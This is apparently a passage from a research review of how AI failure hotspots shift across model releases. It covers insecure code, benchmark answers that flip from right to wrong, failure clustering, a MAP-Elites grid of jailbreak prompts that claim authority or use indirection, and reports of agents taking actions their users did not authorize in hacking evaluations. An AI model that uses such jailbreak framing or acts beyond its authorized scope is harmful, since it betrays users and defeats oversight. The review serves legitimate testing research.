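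The many rates of exactly 0% or 100% call for caution because some categories contain only one or two tasks. A jump from 0% to 100% may mean that a model changed its solution to a single task. Collecting 100 programs instead of ten makes the rate for that task more precise, but provides no information about other tasks in the category. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore treat their results by category as observations about the benchmark's tasks. Developers may also have trained newer models on those tasks, which were public before most of the models came out. This could exaggerate the improvements, though it would not explain why some flaws persisted or grew worse.

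The two studies agree closely where they overlap. Both found log injection and response splitting near the maximum, and both found more out-of-bounds reads in newer proprietary models. They also found similar progress at OpenAI, with the one-attempt gap falling from 0.36 to 0.14 across Cannavale and colleagues' four releases and from 0.30 to 0.13 across the later study's three flagships. They differ on response splitting, where GPT-5 did much better than GPT-5.2. Cannavale and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning, which may explain the difference.

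The two studies disagree about models with published weights. Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not significantly for Llama, whose rates for path traversal and cross-site scripting stayed at 93% or more in all four releases. They concluded that proprietary models were improving while open ones stagnated. The later study found significant progress in all five open families. DeepSeek's 50-attempt gap shrank by 0.16, about as much as OpenAI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro's one-attempt gap was 0.28, close to the 0.296 that Cannavale and colleagues measured for Llama 4 Scout.

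The wider sample is more persuasive on this point because the earlier study included only one open family, Llama. Cannavale and colleagues understate the progress they found in proprietary models. They call it marginal and cite a reduction of about 0.05 in the gap, but that figure covers only the step from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. By GPT-5.2, the reduction was 0.216.

### What happens at the middle release

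Security temporarily worsened in three families, which a comparison of only the first and newest releases would miss. Between the first and middle releases, the 50-attempt gap widened by 0.074 for Qwen, 0.042 for Z.ai and 0.036 for Moonshot. By the newest release, Z.ai's gap was significantly narrower than at the first release, and the gaps for Qwen and Moonshot were no longer significantly different from their first-release levels.

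With one attempt, none of the three gaps changed significantly at the middle release. The middle models therefore seem to have lost the ability to produce any secure solution to some tasks, while staying about as secure on average. A developer who tested one program per task could easily have missed this loss.

Qwen's middle flagship, Qwen 3 Coder, was clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 categories with the highest average flaw rates. The newest flagship recovered on all six. Qwen 3 Coder was specialized for code and did not reason before answering, unlike the flagships before and after it, so the temporary decline may be due more to the type of model than to its place in the release sequence. A customer who upgraded to it would still have received less secure code in those categories.

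Individual hotspots can likewise appear and vanish between the first and last releases. In Cannavale and colleagues' results, integer overflow was 100% in GPT-4o but zero in the releases on either side. For Llama, XPath injection went from zero to 93% and 100% before returning to zero. Both categories would look consistently safe to someone who compared only the first and last releases. A tester who used the list from a middle release would use trials on flaws that the next release no longer had.

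Testers need separate histories for flagship models and their cheaper, compact counterparts. OpenAI's compact GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, in most of the 16 categories, although the gap for OpenAI's flagship stayed roughly the same over that release step. Google's compact Gemini 3.7 Flash, by contrast, had a narrower one-attempt gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The same flaw in different languages

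Even a category can be too broad to locate a hotspot. Across all 32 models, 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs checked cryptographic signatures insecurely, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library will not decode a signed token unless the programmer names the permitted algorithm, so nearly every Python program named it. Programs in the other languages usually verified the signature with the right key but accepted algorithms they should have rejected.

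In tasks that required loading stored data, 80% of Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript programs. JavaScript's loading function is safe by default, but the Python tasks imported an unsafe loader, and most models used it. Among the programs the researchers inspected, one in five called the safe version instead, and these were all secure. Every program that used the unsafe loader was insecure.

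These hotspots depend on the library and the wording of the task as well as on the model. A library's maintainers could remove a hotspot by changing a default, even without a new model release. A tester who sees a flaw disappear should therefore check that both releases were tested with the same libraries and prompts.

Cannavale and colleagues concluded that programming language was not a major influence, but they averaged all the flaws in each language and checked whether the overall gap changed in a similar way. Those averages can change similarly even when individual flaws differ sharply. Veracode, which used its own set of tasks, also found uneven changes by language. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 70% of Veracode's tests overall, compared with 68% for GPT-5.5. Between the two releases, the pass rate rose from 70% to 85% in Python and did not change in JavaScript, while C# and Java showed no gain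 like Python's.

For cross-site scripting, a combined rate hides large differences between programming languages in Google's compact Flash models. Their rate of insecure code fell close to zero in Go and Python, where a single function call makes the user's text safe to display. In C, a model has to write that function itself, and every working C program from Gemini 3.7 Flash in this category was still insecure.

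## Questions a new version gets wrong that the old one got right

A list of an old version's failures leaves out negative flips, which are items that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. In the code-security tests, some whole categories that had been safe in older models also became hotspots in newer ones.

Suppose a team runs the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 questions. The old version fails 200 and the new version fails 150. Of those 150 failures, 60 are negative flips, meaning questions the old version got right.

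| | New version fails | New version succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version failed | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Old version succeeded | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The new version fails 45% of the questions the old version failed (90 of 200) and 7.5% of those the old version passed (60 of 800), so its failure rate is six times as high on the old failures. But the 60 new failures make up 40% of its 150 failures, and a team that reran only the old failures would miss all of them.

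*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) reports counts that imply a similar split for a real update. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 failed 32% of the problems that Qwen2 had failed and 4% of those that Qwen2 had solved. The problems Qwen2 had solved still made up 45 of Qwen2.5's 123 failures, or 37%.

*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that newly correct answers can hide lost ones, so a team has to compare the two versions item by item to see how many answers flipped. In the example, overall accuracy rose from 80% to 85% with 110 gains and 60 losses, but it would have risen just as much with 50 gains and no losses, or with 200 gains and 150 losses.

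### Two rates with the same name

Researchers use "negative flip rate" for two quantities. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (*Positive-Congruent Training*, 2020) divide the number of flips by the total number of items, which gives 6% in the example. Sheng and Lu divide it by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 7.5%.

The two rates differ more when the old version was weak. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 mathematics problems, Mistral v0.3 failed 248 of the 449 problems that v0.2 had solved, and Qwen3 failed 180 of the 3,437 that Qwen2.5 had solved. These losses are about 5% and 4% of the whole set, but 55% and 5% of the problems the old versions had solved. A user who relies on particular answers should care about the share of old successes lost, while a tester can use the rate over all items to see how much of a test suite newly fails.

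Yan and colleagues also compared the number of flips with what two unrelated models would produce. If the two versions' failures in the example were independent, 12% of the items (80% × 15%) would be negative flips. The actual figure is half that, because both versions tend to fail the same items.

On multiple-choice questions, some flips are only lucky guesses that ran out. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate their share of all items from the two accuracies and the number of options, k:

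flips from guessing = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

If the 1,000 items had four options each, guessing would account for flips on 0.20 / 3 × 0.15, or 1%, of them, which is 10 of the 60 flips. The true number is probably higher, because the formula applies the new version's overall error rate to questions that the old version had to guess, and the new version's error rate on those is likely higher.

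### From image classifiers to language models

Yan and colleagues at Amazon showed that flips occur in image classifiers even when accuracy stays the same. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights both classified 78.3% of test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences went each way, replacing one network with the other would cause new errors on about 5% of all images. Moving from AlexNet to the much more accurate ResNet-152 still produced a flip rate of 3%.

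Their remedy, positive-congruent training, penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, more heavily on examples the old model got right. Between two small networks of the same design, this cut the flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the error rate stayed near 30%. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks for both the old and new models cut the flip rate to 1.7% but took 16 times as much computing. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a later paper on image classifiers, deals with flips that appear when developers add new categories.

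Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, studied the problem in language models. They trained old and new base models for the same tasks and found more negative flips when the gain between versions was small. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 72.9% between Llama 1 and Llama 2, but 10.3% of the items were negative flips. Between Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%, and only 2.5% of the items were negative flips.

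Part of this difference arises because Phi 1 had far fewer correct answers to lose. As a share of the questions the old version got right, the losses are 14% for Llama and 8% for Phi. On GSM8K the order reverses, with Phi 1.5 failing about 59% of the few problems that Phi 1 had solved, compared with 35% for the Llama update. A small gain is therefore a reason to expect many flips across a test suite, but questions the old version got right can still fail after a large gain.

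Echterhoff and colleagues prevented some of these flips from right to wrong. They trained a small set of extra weights for the new model, pulling its output towards the old model's wherever its own prediction was wrong. For Llama on HellaSwag, this removed about 40% of the flips and raised accuracy by 6.6 points.

A release that keeps its base model can also get questions wrong that the old version got right, because these errors accumulate within a single round of post-training. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model during reinforcement learning. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems that the model now got wrong kept rising. In 21% of 1,275 later checks on training problems it had previously solved in every attempt, the model gave both right and wrong answers.

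### Whether the old version's confidence gives a warning

Before running a new version, a tester would like to know which correct answers are likely to flip to wrong ones. Sheng and Lu tested this on five updates within model families: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 and Gemma 1.1 to 2. Each model answered each question once at temperature zero. One flip was on a problem about the weekly income of a dance teacher who gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425, but Qwen3 counted one class per weekday and answered $2,925.

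The simplest warning signal is the old version's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability the model gave its chosen option. For a written answer, it is the average log-probability of the tokens. Sheng and Lu used AUROC to measure how well low confidence predicts flips. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen flip had lower confidence than a randomly chosen item that stayed right. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

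| Benchmark | Type of task | Items | Old successes lost | AUROC of old confidence, range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 3,000 | 25–29% | 0.74–0.84 | 0.78 |
| GPQA | Multiple choice | 448 | 29–47% | 0.65–0.75 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,319 | 3–24% | 0.54–0.68 | 0.60 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 5,000 | 5–55% | 0.55–0.70 | 0.61 |
| HumanEval | Code | 164 | 10–25% | 0.44–0.64 | 0.53 |
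| MBPP | Code | 500 | 10–14% | 0.48–0.70 | 0.63 |

Low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions and less well on mathematics. Sheng and Lu conclude that it predicted them least well on code, but only HumanEval supports this, since the average for MBPP is slightly above those for mathematics. The HumanEval result is also the least certain, because each update produced only 10 to 17 flips. Its best value, 0.64 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, has a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.83.

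Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the type of answer explains the pattern. A multiple-choice answer depends on one decision, and confidence measures how close that decision was. A program can be fluent and probable throughout and still fail a test because of one mistake. Lucky guesses may also contribute, because a model should have low confidence when it guesses. With ten options per question, guessing would account for about 110 of the 365 flips between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, according to the formula from Harmon and colleagues.

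The relationship can also reverse. Sheng and Lu examined the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because it raised average accuracy by 29 points. On MMLU-Pro, low confidence predicted this update's flips with an AUROC of only 0.30, so the flips tended to be questions on which Llama 2 had been more confident. A tester who prioritized low-confidence questions would have found fewer flips than one who chose questions at random.

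### Signals that need the new version

Sheng and Lu also tested signals that require running the new version. One is the new version's confidence. Others compare the two versions, for example by measuring how much they differ in the probability they assign to a given answer (likelihood drift) or in their internal states on the same text.

A signal can look useful just because it repeats what confidence already shows. Sheng and Lu checked for this with what they call the added-value test. They fitted a simple statistical model that predicted flips from the new version's confidence, then added one other signal and measured the change in AUROC on held-out data.

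No signal passed it for every task and update. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and other signals of uncertainty added little. On MATH, likelihood drift measured on the new version's answer added 0.06 to 0.08 to the score for three of the five updates and almost nothing for the other two. On HumanEval, the same signal changed the score by between −0.11 and +0.22. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

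On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, the difference between the two versions' probabilities over the options scored almost perfectly, at 0.94 or more. The score was this high only because the test included only questions the old version had answered correctly, so any change of answer was a flip by definition.

These signals are of little use for choosing tests when the correct answers are known, because once the new version has answered, the tester can check whether it was right. The signals could help a team decide which answers to send to an expensive human grader, or which live requests to send back to the old version. In live use, however, nobody knows which questions the old version would have got right, and without that information the AUROC of new-version confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

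Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version in three cases. For Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, choosing requests by the new version's confidence repaired 40% of the flips. For Gemma on HumanEval, confidence repaired none, while comparing the two versions' token probabilities repaired 29%. Going back to the old version also loses the new version's improvements, and Gemma on HumanEval was the only case in which a comparison signal clearly raised overall accuracy, by 1.8 points. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a team should expect weaker results.

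### Adding near-misses to a test list

A near-miss is an item the old version got right with low confidence. In the 1,000-item example, suppose the team reruns the 200 old failures and adds 160 near-misses, a fifth of the items the old version got right. The table shows how many of the 60 flips those near-misses would contain, assuming confidence scores are normally distributed with the same spread for flips and other items.

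| AUROC of old confidence | Flips among the 160 near-misses | Failures found in total (out of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (as on MMLU-Pro) | 33 | 123 |
| 0.60 (as on GSM8K) | 18 | 108 |
| 0.53 (as on HumanEval) | 14 | 104 |
| 0.50 (random choice) | 12 | 102 |

Near-misses are worth adding for multiple-choice questions, where about one in five would fail. The old failures should still come first, because they fail more than twice as often. At an AUROC of 0.60, testing near-misses finds only six more failures than a random choice would, and at 0.53 only two more. If HumanEval is typical, a random sample of old successes would therefore do almost as well for code. A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of how many old successes the new version gets wrong.

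Even in the best case, 27 flips remain among the 640 items that the old version got right with higher confidence. Yan and colleagues had seen the same problem in image classifiers, where uncertainty was higher on average for flips than for other images but did not clearly separate the two.

### How many flips are noise

Some of these flips may be sampling noise, since a single answer does not show whether a model gets a question right every time or only 55% of the time.

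Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, therefore gave each model ten attempts at each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The models came from two of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied, Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. The index is the change in a question's success rate divided by the standard error of the difference. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

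For the Llama update, comparing single answers at temperature zero flagged 329 questions as changed, for better or worse. Of these, 83 (25%) showed no reliable change over ten attempts. The comparison also missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, often because the success rate had shifted without moving the most likely answer from right to wrong.

The index counts some noise as reliable change. Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in an update, including the many that a model always got right or always got wrong, which makes the error look small. For Llama, a change of 0.2 in the success rate was enough to count as reliable. A question with an unchanged true success rate of 50% would show a change that large by chance about half the time. Therefore, probably more than 25% of single-answer flips are false alarms, and such flips probably miss less than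 42% of real changes.

But noise cannot explain the larger changes. Among the questions whose success rate reliably changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the median change was 90 percentage points. Qwen3 did reliably worse on about 13% of the 2,000 questions, even though its overall accuracy was 2.8 points higher.

How much the noise matters depends on what the team wants to learn. If both versions get an item right 70% of the time, a tester who wants to know what the update broke should not count it as a flip. But the item still belongs on a list of the new version's failures, because the new version will fail it in 30% of attempts.

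### Larger models and safety tests

Sheng and Lu tested only open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, partly because several of their signals need access to a model's internals. Only one of these models, Qwen3, had a reasoning mode, and they turned it off. Larger models may lose fewer previously correct answers. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training and found that larger models generally lost fewer when developers taught them to follow instructions.

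New versions of commercial models still get questions wrong that the old ones got right, sometimes on a large scale. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive models to grade how well a passage answers a search query and compared the grades with human ones. With one fixed prompt, GPT-4o mini matched the human grade for 55.8% of passages in one dataset, and GPT-5 mini for 35.6%. GPT-5 mini must therefore have misgraded at least 36% of the passages that GPT-4o mini graded correctly. With a different prompt, GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-4o mini. Testers who use a model to judge failures face the same risk when they upgrade that model.

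Sheng and Lu's benchmarks all measure capability, so their results do not show whether low confidence in a refusal predicts that the next release will comply. The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues offers some support for using a different warning sign, a prompt that breaks the old model in some of its repeated trials. Prompts in that experiment rarely went from almost never breaking one model to almost always breaking another, so most new hotspots would have produced some failures in repeated trials of the old model. A tester can count those failures without access to the model's probabilities. However, a commercial model that refuses nearly every harmful request would produce far fewer partial failures than the small models in that experiment did.

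## Maps of failure clusters across model generations

The testers in the previous cases chose their areas before they started, as sets of prompts, code flaws or benchmark questions. Such sets cover only the weaknesses that somebody thought to include. An automated search can find others because it writes new tests as it runs. A program generates a test and gives it to the model. If the model fails, the program saves the test and writes others like it. It then places the failures in a space where similar ones lie close together, and groups them. The result is a map of the model's failures, which a tester can compare with a map of the next release.

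Two maps can differ because the model changed or because the search took a different path. Two studies published in 2026 mapped successive models, and in both it is hard to tell these causes apart.

### How ProbeLLM finds and groups failures

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for questions a model answers wrongly. The search starts from benchmark questions that the model has already failed. A second model then writes new questions, either on a topic unlike those already tried (macro search) or on the same topic with a detail changed, such as a name or a number (micro search). The second model can search the web and run code to establish the right answer. GPT-5.2 then marks the tested model's answer right or wrong by comparing it with the one the second model established.

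A method called Monte Carlo tree search decides which question to build on next. The questions form a tree, in which each new question branches off the one it came from. The program scores each branch by its failure rate so far, plus a bonus for branches it has seldom tried:

score = failures / tests + β × √(ln(tests in parent branch) / tests)

Here β sets the size of the bonus. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent branch has had 50 tests. In one branch, the model has failed 12 of 20 tests, which gives a score of 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82. In another, it has failed one of two, which gives 0.50 + 0.70 = 1.20, so the search takes its next question from the second branch. If the model fails four of the next eight tests there, the second branch's score drops to 0.82, just below the first branch's new score of 0.83, and the search returns to the first branch.

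To group the failures, Huang and colleagues first have a model describe each error in words. An embedding model then converts each question and its error description together into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They include the description because questions alone would tend to group by topic, even when the mistakes were quite different. HDBSCAN, a clustering program, then finds dense groups and leaves out isolated failures. For five models, it left out between 32% and 51% of the failures.

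The remaining clusters seem coherent. Human reviewers shown five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, picked the odd one out 93% of the time. They also judged 94% of the reference answers correct.

### Fewer clusters in newer GPT models

Huang and colleagues ran the search on four OpenAI models and four from the French company Mistral, using questions based on four benchmarks.

| Model | Released | Average error rate | Clusters |
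|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 29% | 5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | September 2023 | 81% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | May 2024 | 78% | 20 |
| Ministral 8B | October 2024 | 74% | 19 |
| Ministral 3 8B | December 2025 | 57% | 16 |

They conclude that newer GPT models are eliminating whole categories of error and that the remaining failures are in narrower subjects. The Mistral results support this less well, because the error rate fell by 24 points but the number of clusters ended where it began.

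The GPT cluster count may also have fallen because there were fewer failures to group. If each model took 100 tests per benchmark, as in the main experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced about 300 failures and GPT-5.2 about 115. The old model then had 19 failures per cluster and the new one 23, including failures that HDBSCAN left unclustered. Across 12 models in the main experiments, the number of clusters correlated strongly with the error rate (r = 0.86). Huang and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models fail in more varied ways, but the same correlation would appear if HDBSCAN found more clusters in larger sets of failures. Clustering an equal number of failures from each model would help separate the two explanations.

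Huang and colleagues drew a map that links similar failures across model generations and colours persisting clusters differently from isolated ones. The persisting clusters would interest a tester most, but the text neither names nor counts them, so we can't calculate retention. It does describe an isolated cluster in GPT-5.2, about hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. Even this cluster may not be new, because the search writes different questions for each model and the older models may never have faced one on hyperfine splitting. Giving them the questions GPT-5.2 failed would show whether they fail too, but the study doesn't report such a test.

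### Why these error rates are not rates in ordinary use

GPT-5.2 failed 29% of these tests, but this doesn't mean it gets 29% of its users' questions wrong. ProbeLLM's *Core Concepts* explains that the search selects branches with a high error rate or few visits, so it keeps returning to subjects where the model fails.

Suppose a model fails 2% of questions on most topics and 40% on a few hard ones. If a tenth of users' questions concern the hard topics, it fails 5.8% of their questions overall. In a search that uses 70% of its tests on the hard topics, the failure rate would be about 29%.

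The reported rate also changes with the search method. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with questions based on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The error rate was 90% with ProbeLLM, 46% with AutoDetect, an earlier system, and 38% with PAIR, a method designed to find jailbreaks. The fall from 75% to 29% across the GPT models is still evidence of progress, because it is large and comes from one search method, but it doesn't measure how much errors fell for users.

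### A grid of jailbreak prompts

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped jailbreak prompts on two axes chosen in advance. One measures how indirectly a prompt makes its request, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical story. The other measures how much authority the prompt claims, from none to that of an expert or administrator. A model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes. Dividing each axis into 25 steps gives 625 cells.

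The MAP-Elites algorithm fills the grid, starting from 100 seed prompts. In each round it picks a prompt from a random filled cell and alters it. Half the time it changes how indirect or authoritative the prompt is, and otherwise it paraphrases the prompt, swaps names, adds a hostile suffix or blends two prompts. The tested model answers the new prompt, and two judge models score the answer for ten kinds of harm. The highest of these scores becomes the prompt's score, from 0 to 1. The new prompt replaces the one already in its cell if it scores higher. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as failing if its best prompt scores above 0.5.

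A failing cell records the worst answer the search found there, so a cell that failed once in 50 attempts looks the same as one that failed every time. For Llama 3 8B, 370 of the 394 filled cells had failed after 15,000 rounds, but this does not mean that the model complies with 94% of jailbreak prompts.

Munshi and colleagues also ran shorter searches, with 3,000 queries each, on Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. They report that 28 cells failed in all five models, 30 in four, 28 in three, 43 in two and 64 in only one, for a total of 193. They also report that 296 cells never failed, but this accounts for only 489 of the grid's 625 cells. The 296 figure is probably wrong, because the total of 193 is reasonably consistent with the average number of failing cells reported for each model. If so, 432 cells never failed.

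All five models fail in 28 of the same cells, whereas we would expect fewer than one shared cell if each model's failing cells lay at random on the grid. In each of these cells, the models fail on the same style of prompt but not necessarily on the same kind of harm. A cell records only the highest score across the ten harms, so its highest-scoring prompt could concern fraud for one model and malware for another.

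### Overlap within and between model families

Of the five models, only Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 are generations of the same product line. Their maps overlapped less than those of Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies. The table gives Jaccard overlaps from Munshi and colleagues. The chance figures assume that each model's filled cells are randomly placed on the grid and that each map has the average size reported for that model.

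| Pair | Jaccard overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Haiku 3.5 and Mistral Large 3 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Haiku 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 |

With maps of average size, an overlap of 0.50 means that about 75% of the cells on Haiku 3.5's map were also on Haiku 4.5's, well above the 24% expected by chance. However, Haiku 3.5 overlapped slightly more with each of the two models from other companies than with its own successor. On these figures, a tester preparing for Haiku 4.5 would have had no reason to prefer the old Haiku map to a competitor's. Chang and colleagues found something similar in small models, where most of an old list's value came from prompts that break many models.

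The overlaps may reflect the search more than the models. The maps include filled cells whose best prompt scored below 0.5. For Haiku 4.5, the searches filled about 147 cells on average, and only 95 of them failed. The scoring model also places a prompt on the grid by its wording alone, before the tested model has answered. If the searches started from the same seed prompts and altered them in the same ways, they would fill many of the same cells for any model.

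The scoring may concentrate the prompts further. The 12 shared cells with the highest average scores lie on only five of the 25 steps of indirection and five of the 25 steps of authority, possibly because the scoring model gives round numbers such as 0.4 and 0.8 more often than others. If only 250 of the 625 cells were easy to reach in 3,000 queries, chance overlap would rise to 0.35 for the two Haiku models and 0.48 for Maverick and Mistral. The observed overlaps would still exceed chance, but by much less.

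Munshi and colleagues also don't report how much maps of the same model overlap, though they ran each search three times. The overlap could be low for Maverick, whose runs covered 24% of the grid on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Runs that covered 9%, 24% and 39% would fit those numbers, and the smallest and largest of those maps could overlap by at most 0.24. Haiku 4.5's runs varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Without a baseline from repeated runs, the difference between 0.50 and 0.55 is too small to interpret, and even the gap between 0.50 and 0.69 is uncertain.

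### When failures move to a later stage of a task

An area can also be a stage within a task. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a simulated hacking task that required finding a generated value, completing eight intermediate steps and then using the value to reach the final result. The researchers recorded whether the agent had seen the value, so they could tell whether a run failed before or after that point.

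Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the same task with the same software and limits. In runs where the agent received no useful hints, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31 of 87 times, and 30 of those failures came before it had seen the value. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed 51 of 91 times, and 50 of those failures came after it had seen the value.

The task's failure rate rose from 36% with the older model to 56% with the newer one, so a tester who counted failures by task would conclude that the hotspot had persisted and grown worse, while counting by stage would show that it had moved almost completely to a later stage. The older model succeeded in 56 of the 57 runs in which it saw the value, so its early failures were not hiding the same later weakness. Shao and colleagues treat the comparison between generations as descriptive. It covers only one task, and they did not establish why the newer model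 failed at the later stage.

In other cases, early failures can hide later ones, because users whose model crashes never see its wrong answers. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) used user reports to locate failures in open models. Crashes made up 60% of the reports for the original Qwen. They were still common in Qwen2.5, but the share of reports about incorrect behaviour had risen from 21% to 40%. These are shares of reports, not failure rates, so a fall in crashes alone would raise the share of every other problem.

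### How the method shapes the map

Changing the search method can change the number of hotspots found, even when the model stays the same. Munshi and colleagues ran several methods on GPT-OSS-20B with 15,000 queries each. MAP-Elites filled 36% of the grid and found 146 failing cells, while PAIR filled 63% and found 73. A team that mapped one release with PAIR and the next with MAP-Elites could therefore see its hotspot count double even if the model had not changed.

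Changing the model that writes the questions can have a similar effect. In the comparison of generations, GPT-5.2 had five clusters and GPT-4o mini had ten. In a separate experiment on the same four benchmarks, Huang and colleagues found ten clusters for GPT-5.2 when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the questions and ten when Llama 3.3 70B did. A higher error rate can't explain much of the increase with Claude's questions, because GPT-5.2's error rate was 32%, close to the 29% in the comparison of generations.

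An empty cell is ambiguous too. Munshi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with three defences that filtered or rewrote prompts before the model saw them. This resembles a release that changes only the safeguards. With the strictest defence, 27% of the 370 failing cells still failed. But the new map had only about 117 filled cells, so at least 253 of the 269 cells that stopped failing were blank. A blank can mean that the search never produced a suitable prompt for that cell, which would leave the hotspot untested. It can also mean that the defence removed the hotspot, because the program leaves a cell empty if the score is below 0.05, when the model handles such prompts almost perfectly.

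Munshi and colleagues also offer a proof that defences of this kind cannot remove some failing regions. The proof applies if the defence treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe prompts unchanged, and if the region's scores exceed the 0.5 threshold by a large enough margin. The required margin depends on how sharply scores change between neighbouring prompts. With their upper estimate of that sharpness, the margin would have to be about 95, but the largest possible margin is 0.5. The relevant sharpness could be much lower, but their estimates do not show that the regions they found meet the condition.

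The choice of a map's axes matters as much as the search. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) notes that expert users of MAP-Elites choose which behaviours the grid will measure. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) used the same algorithm on models that grade mathematical reasoning, with five kinds of misleading edit on one axis of the grid and five sizes of edit on the other. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups prompts by the similarity of their text.

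Suppose an old release fails on requests for malware disguised as fiction, and the new one fails on requests for fraud disguised as fiction. The hotspot has stayed in the same cell on a grid of indirection and authority, but it has moved on a grid with one row for each kind of harm. Both maps are accurate, but a team that wants to train the model against disguised requests needs the first, and a team that assigns testers by subject needs the second.

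Cluster boundaries depend on settings such as the minimum cluster size. Huang and colleagues varied two such settings and looked at pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination. Depending on the model, those pairs shared a cluster in 55% to 82% of combinations on average. The researchers call this highly stable, but at the lower end, the average pair is separated in almost half the combinations. Clustering each release separately could therefore make an old weakness look new. Clustering the failures from both releases together would at least give both the same boundaries.

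A tester can check the maps more directly by running the failures saved from each release on the other. If the new release still fails on old prompts from a cell that is blank on its own map, the search missed a surviving hotspot. If the old release fails on prompts from a cluster that looks new, the weakness was already there. Each prompt needs several fresh trials on both releases to allow for regression to the mean. Repeating the search on the old release would show how much two maps of the same release differ, which gives a baseline for comparing maps across releases.

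## Out-of-scope actions by OpenAI's agents across releases

A tester who cares about one known weakness can run the same test for it on each new release, without mapping all of the model's failures. Several organizations have tested AI agents this way for actions their users did not authorize. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Its scope is the systems and actions the user has allowed. For example, an agent asked to price a flight would go out of scope by buying the ticket.

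The measured change in out-of-scope actions between OpenAI's recent models depends heavily on the test. From GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the rate rose more than fourfold in a British government test but fell sharply in several of OpenAI's own tests.

### A steady rate up to GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives agents hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. Each exercise has a scope and a set of rules. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often agents went outside the scope or broke the rules. An automated monitor checked the transcripts. It can miss cases, so AISI treats the counts as lower bounds.

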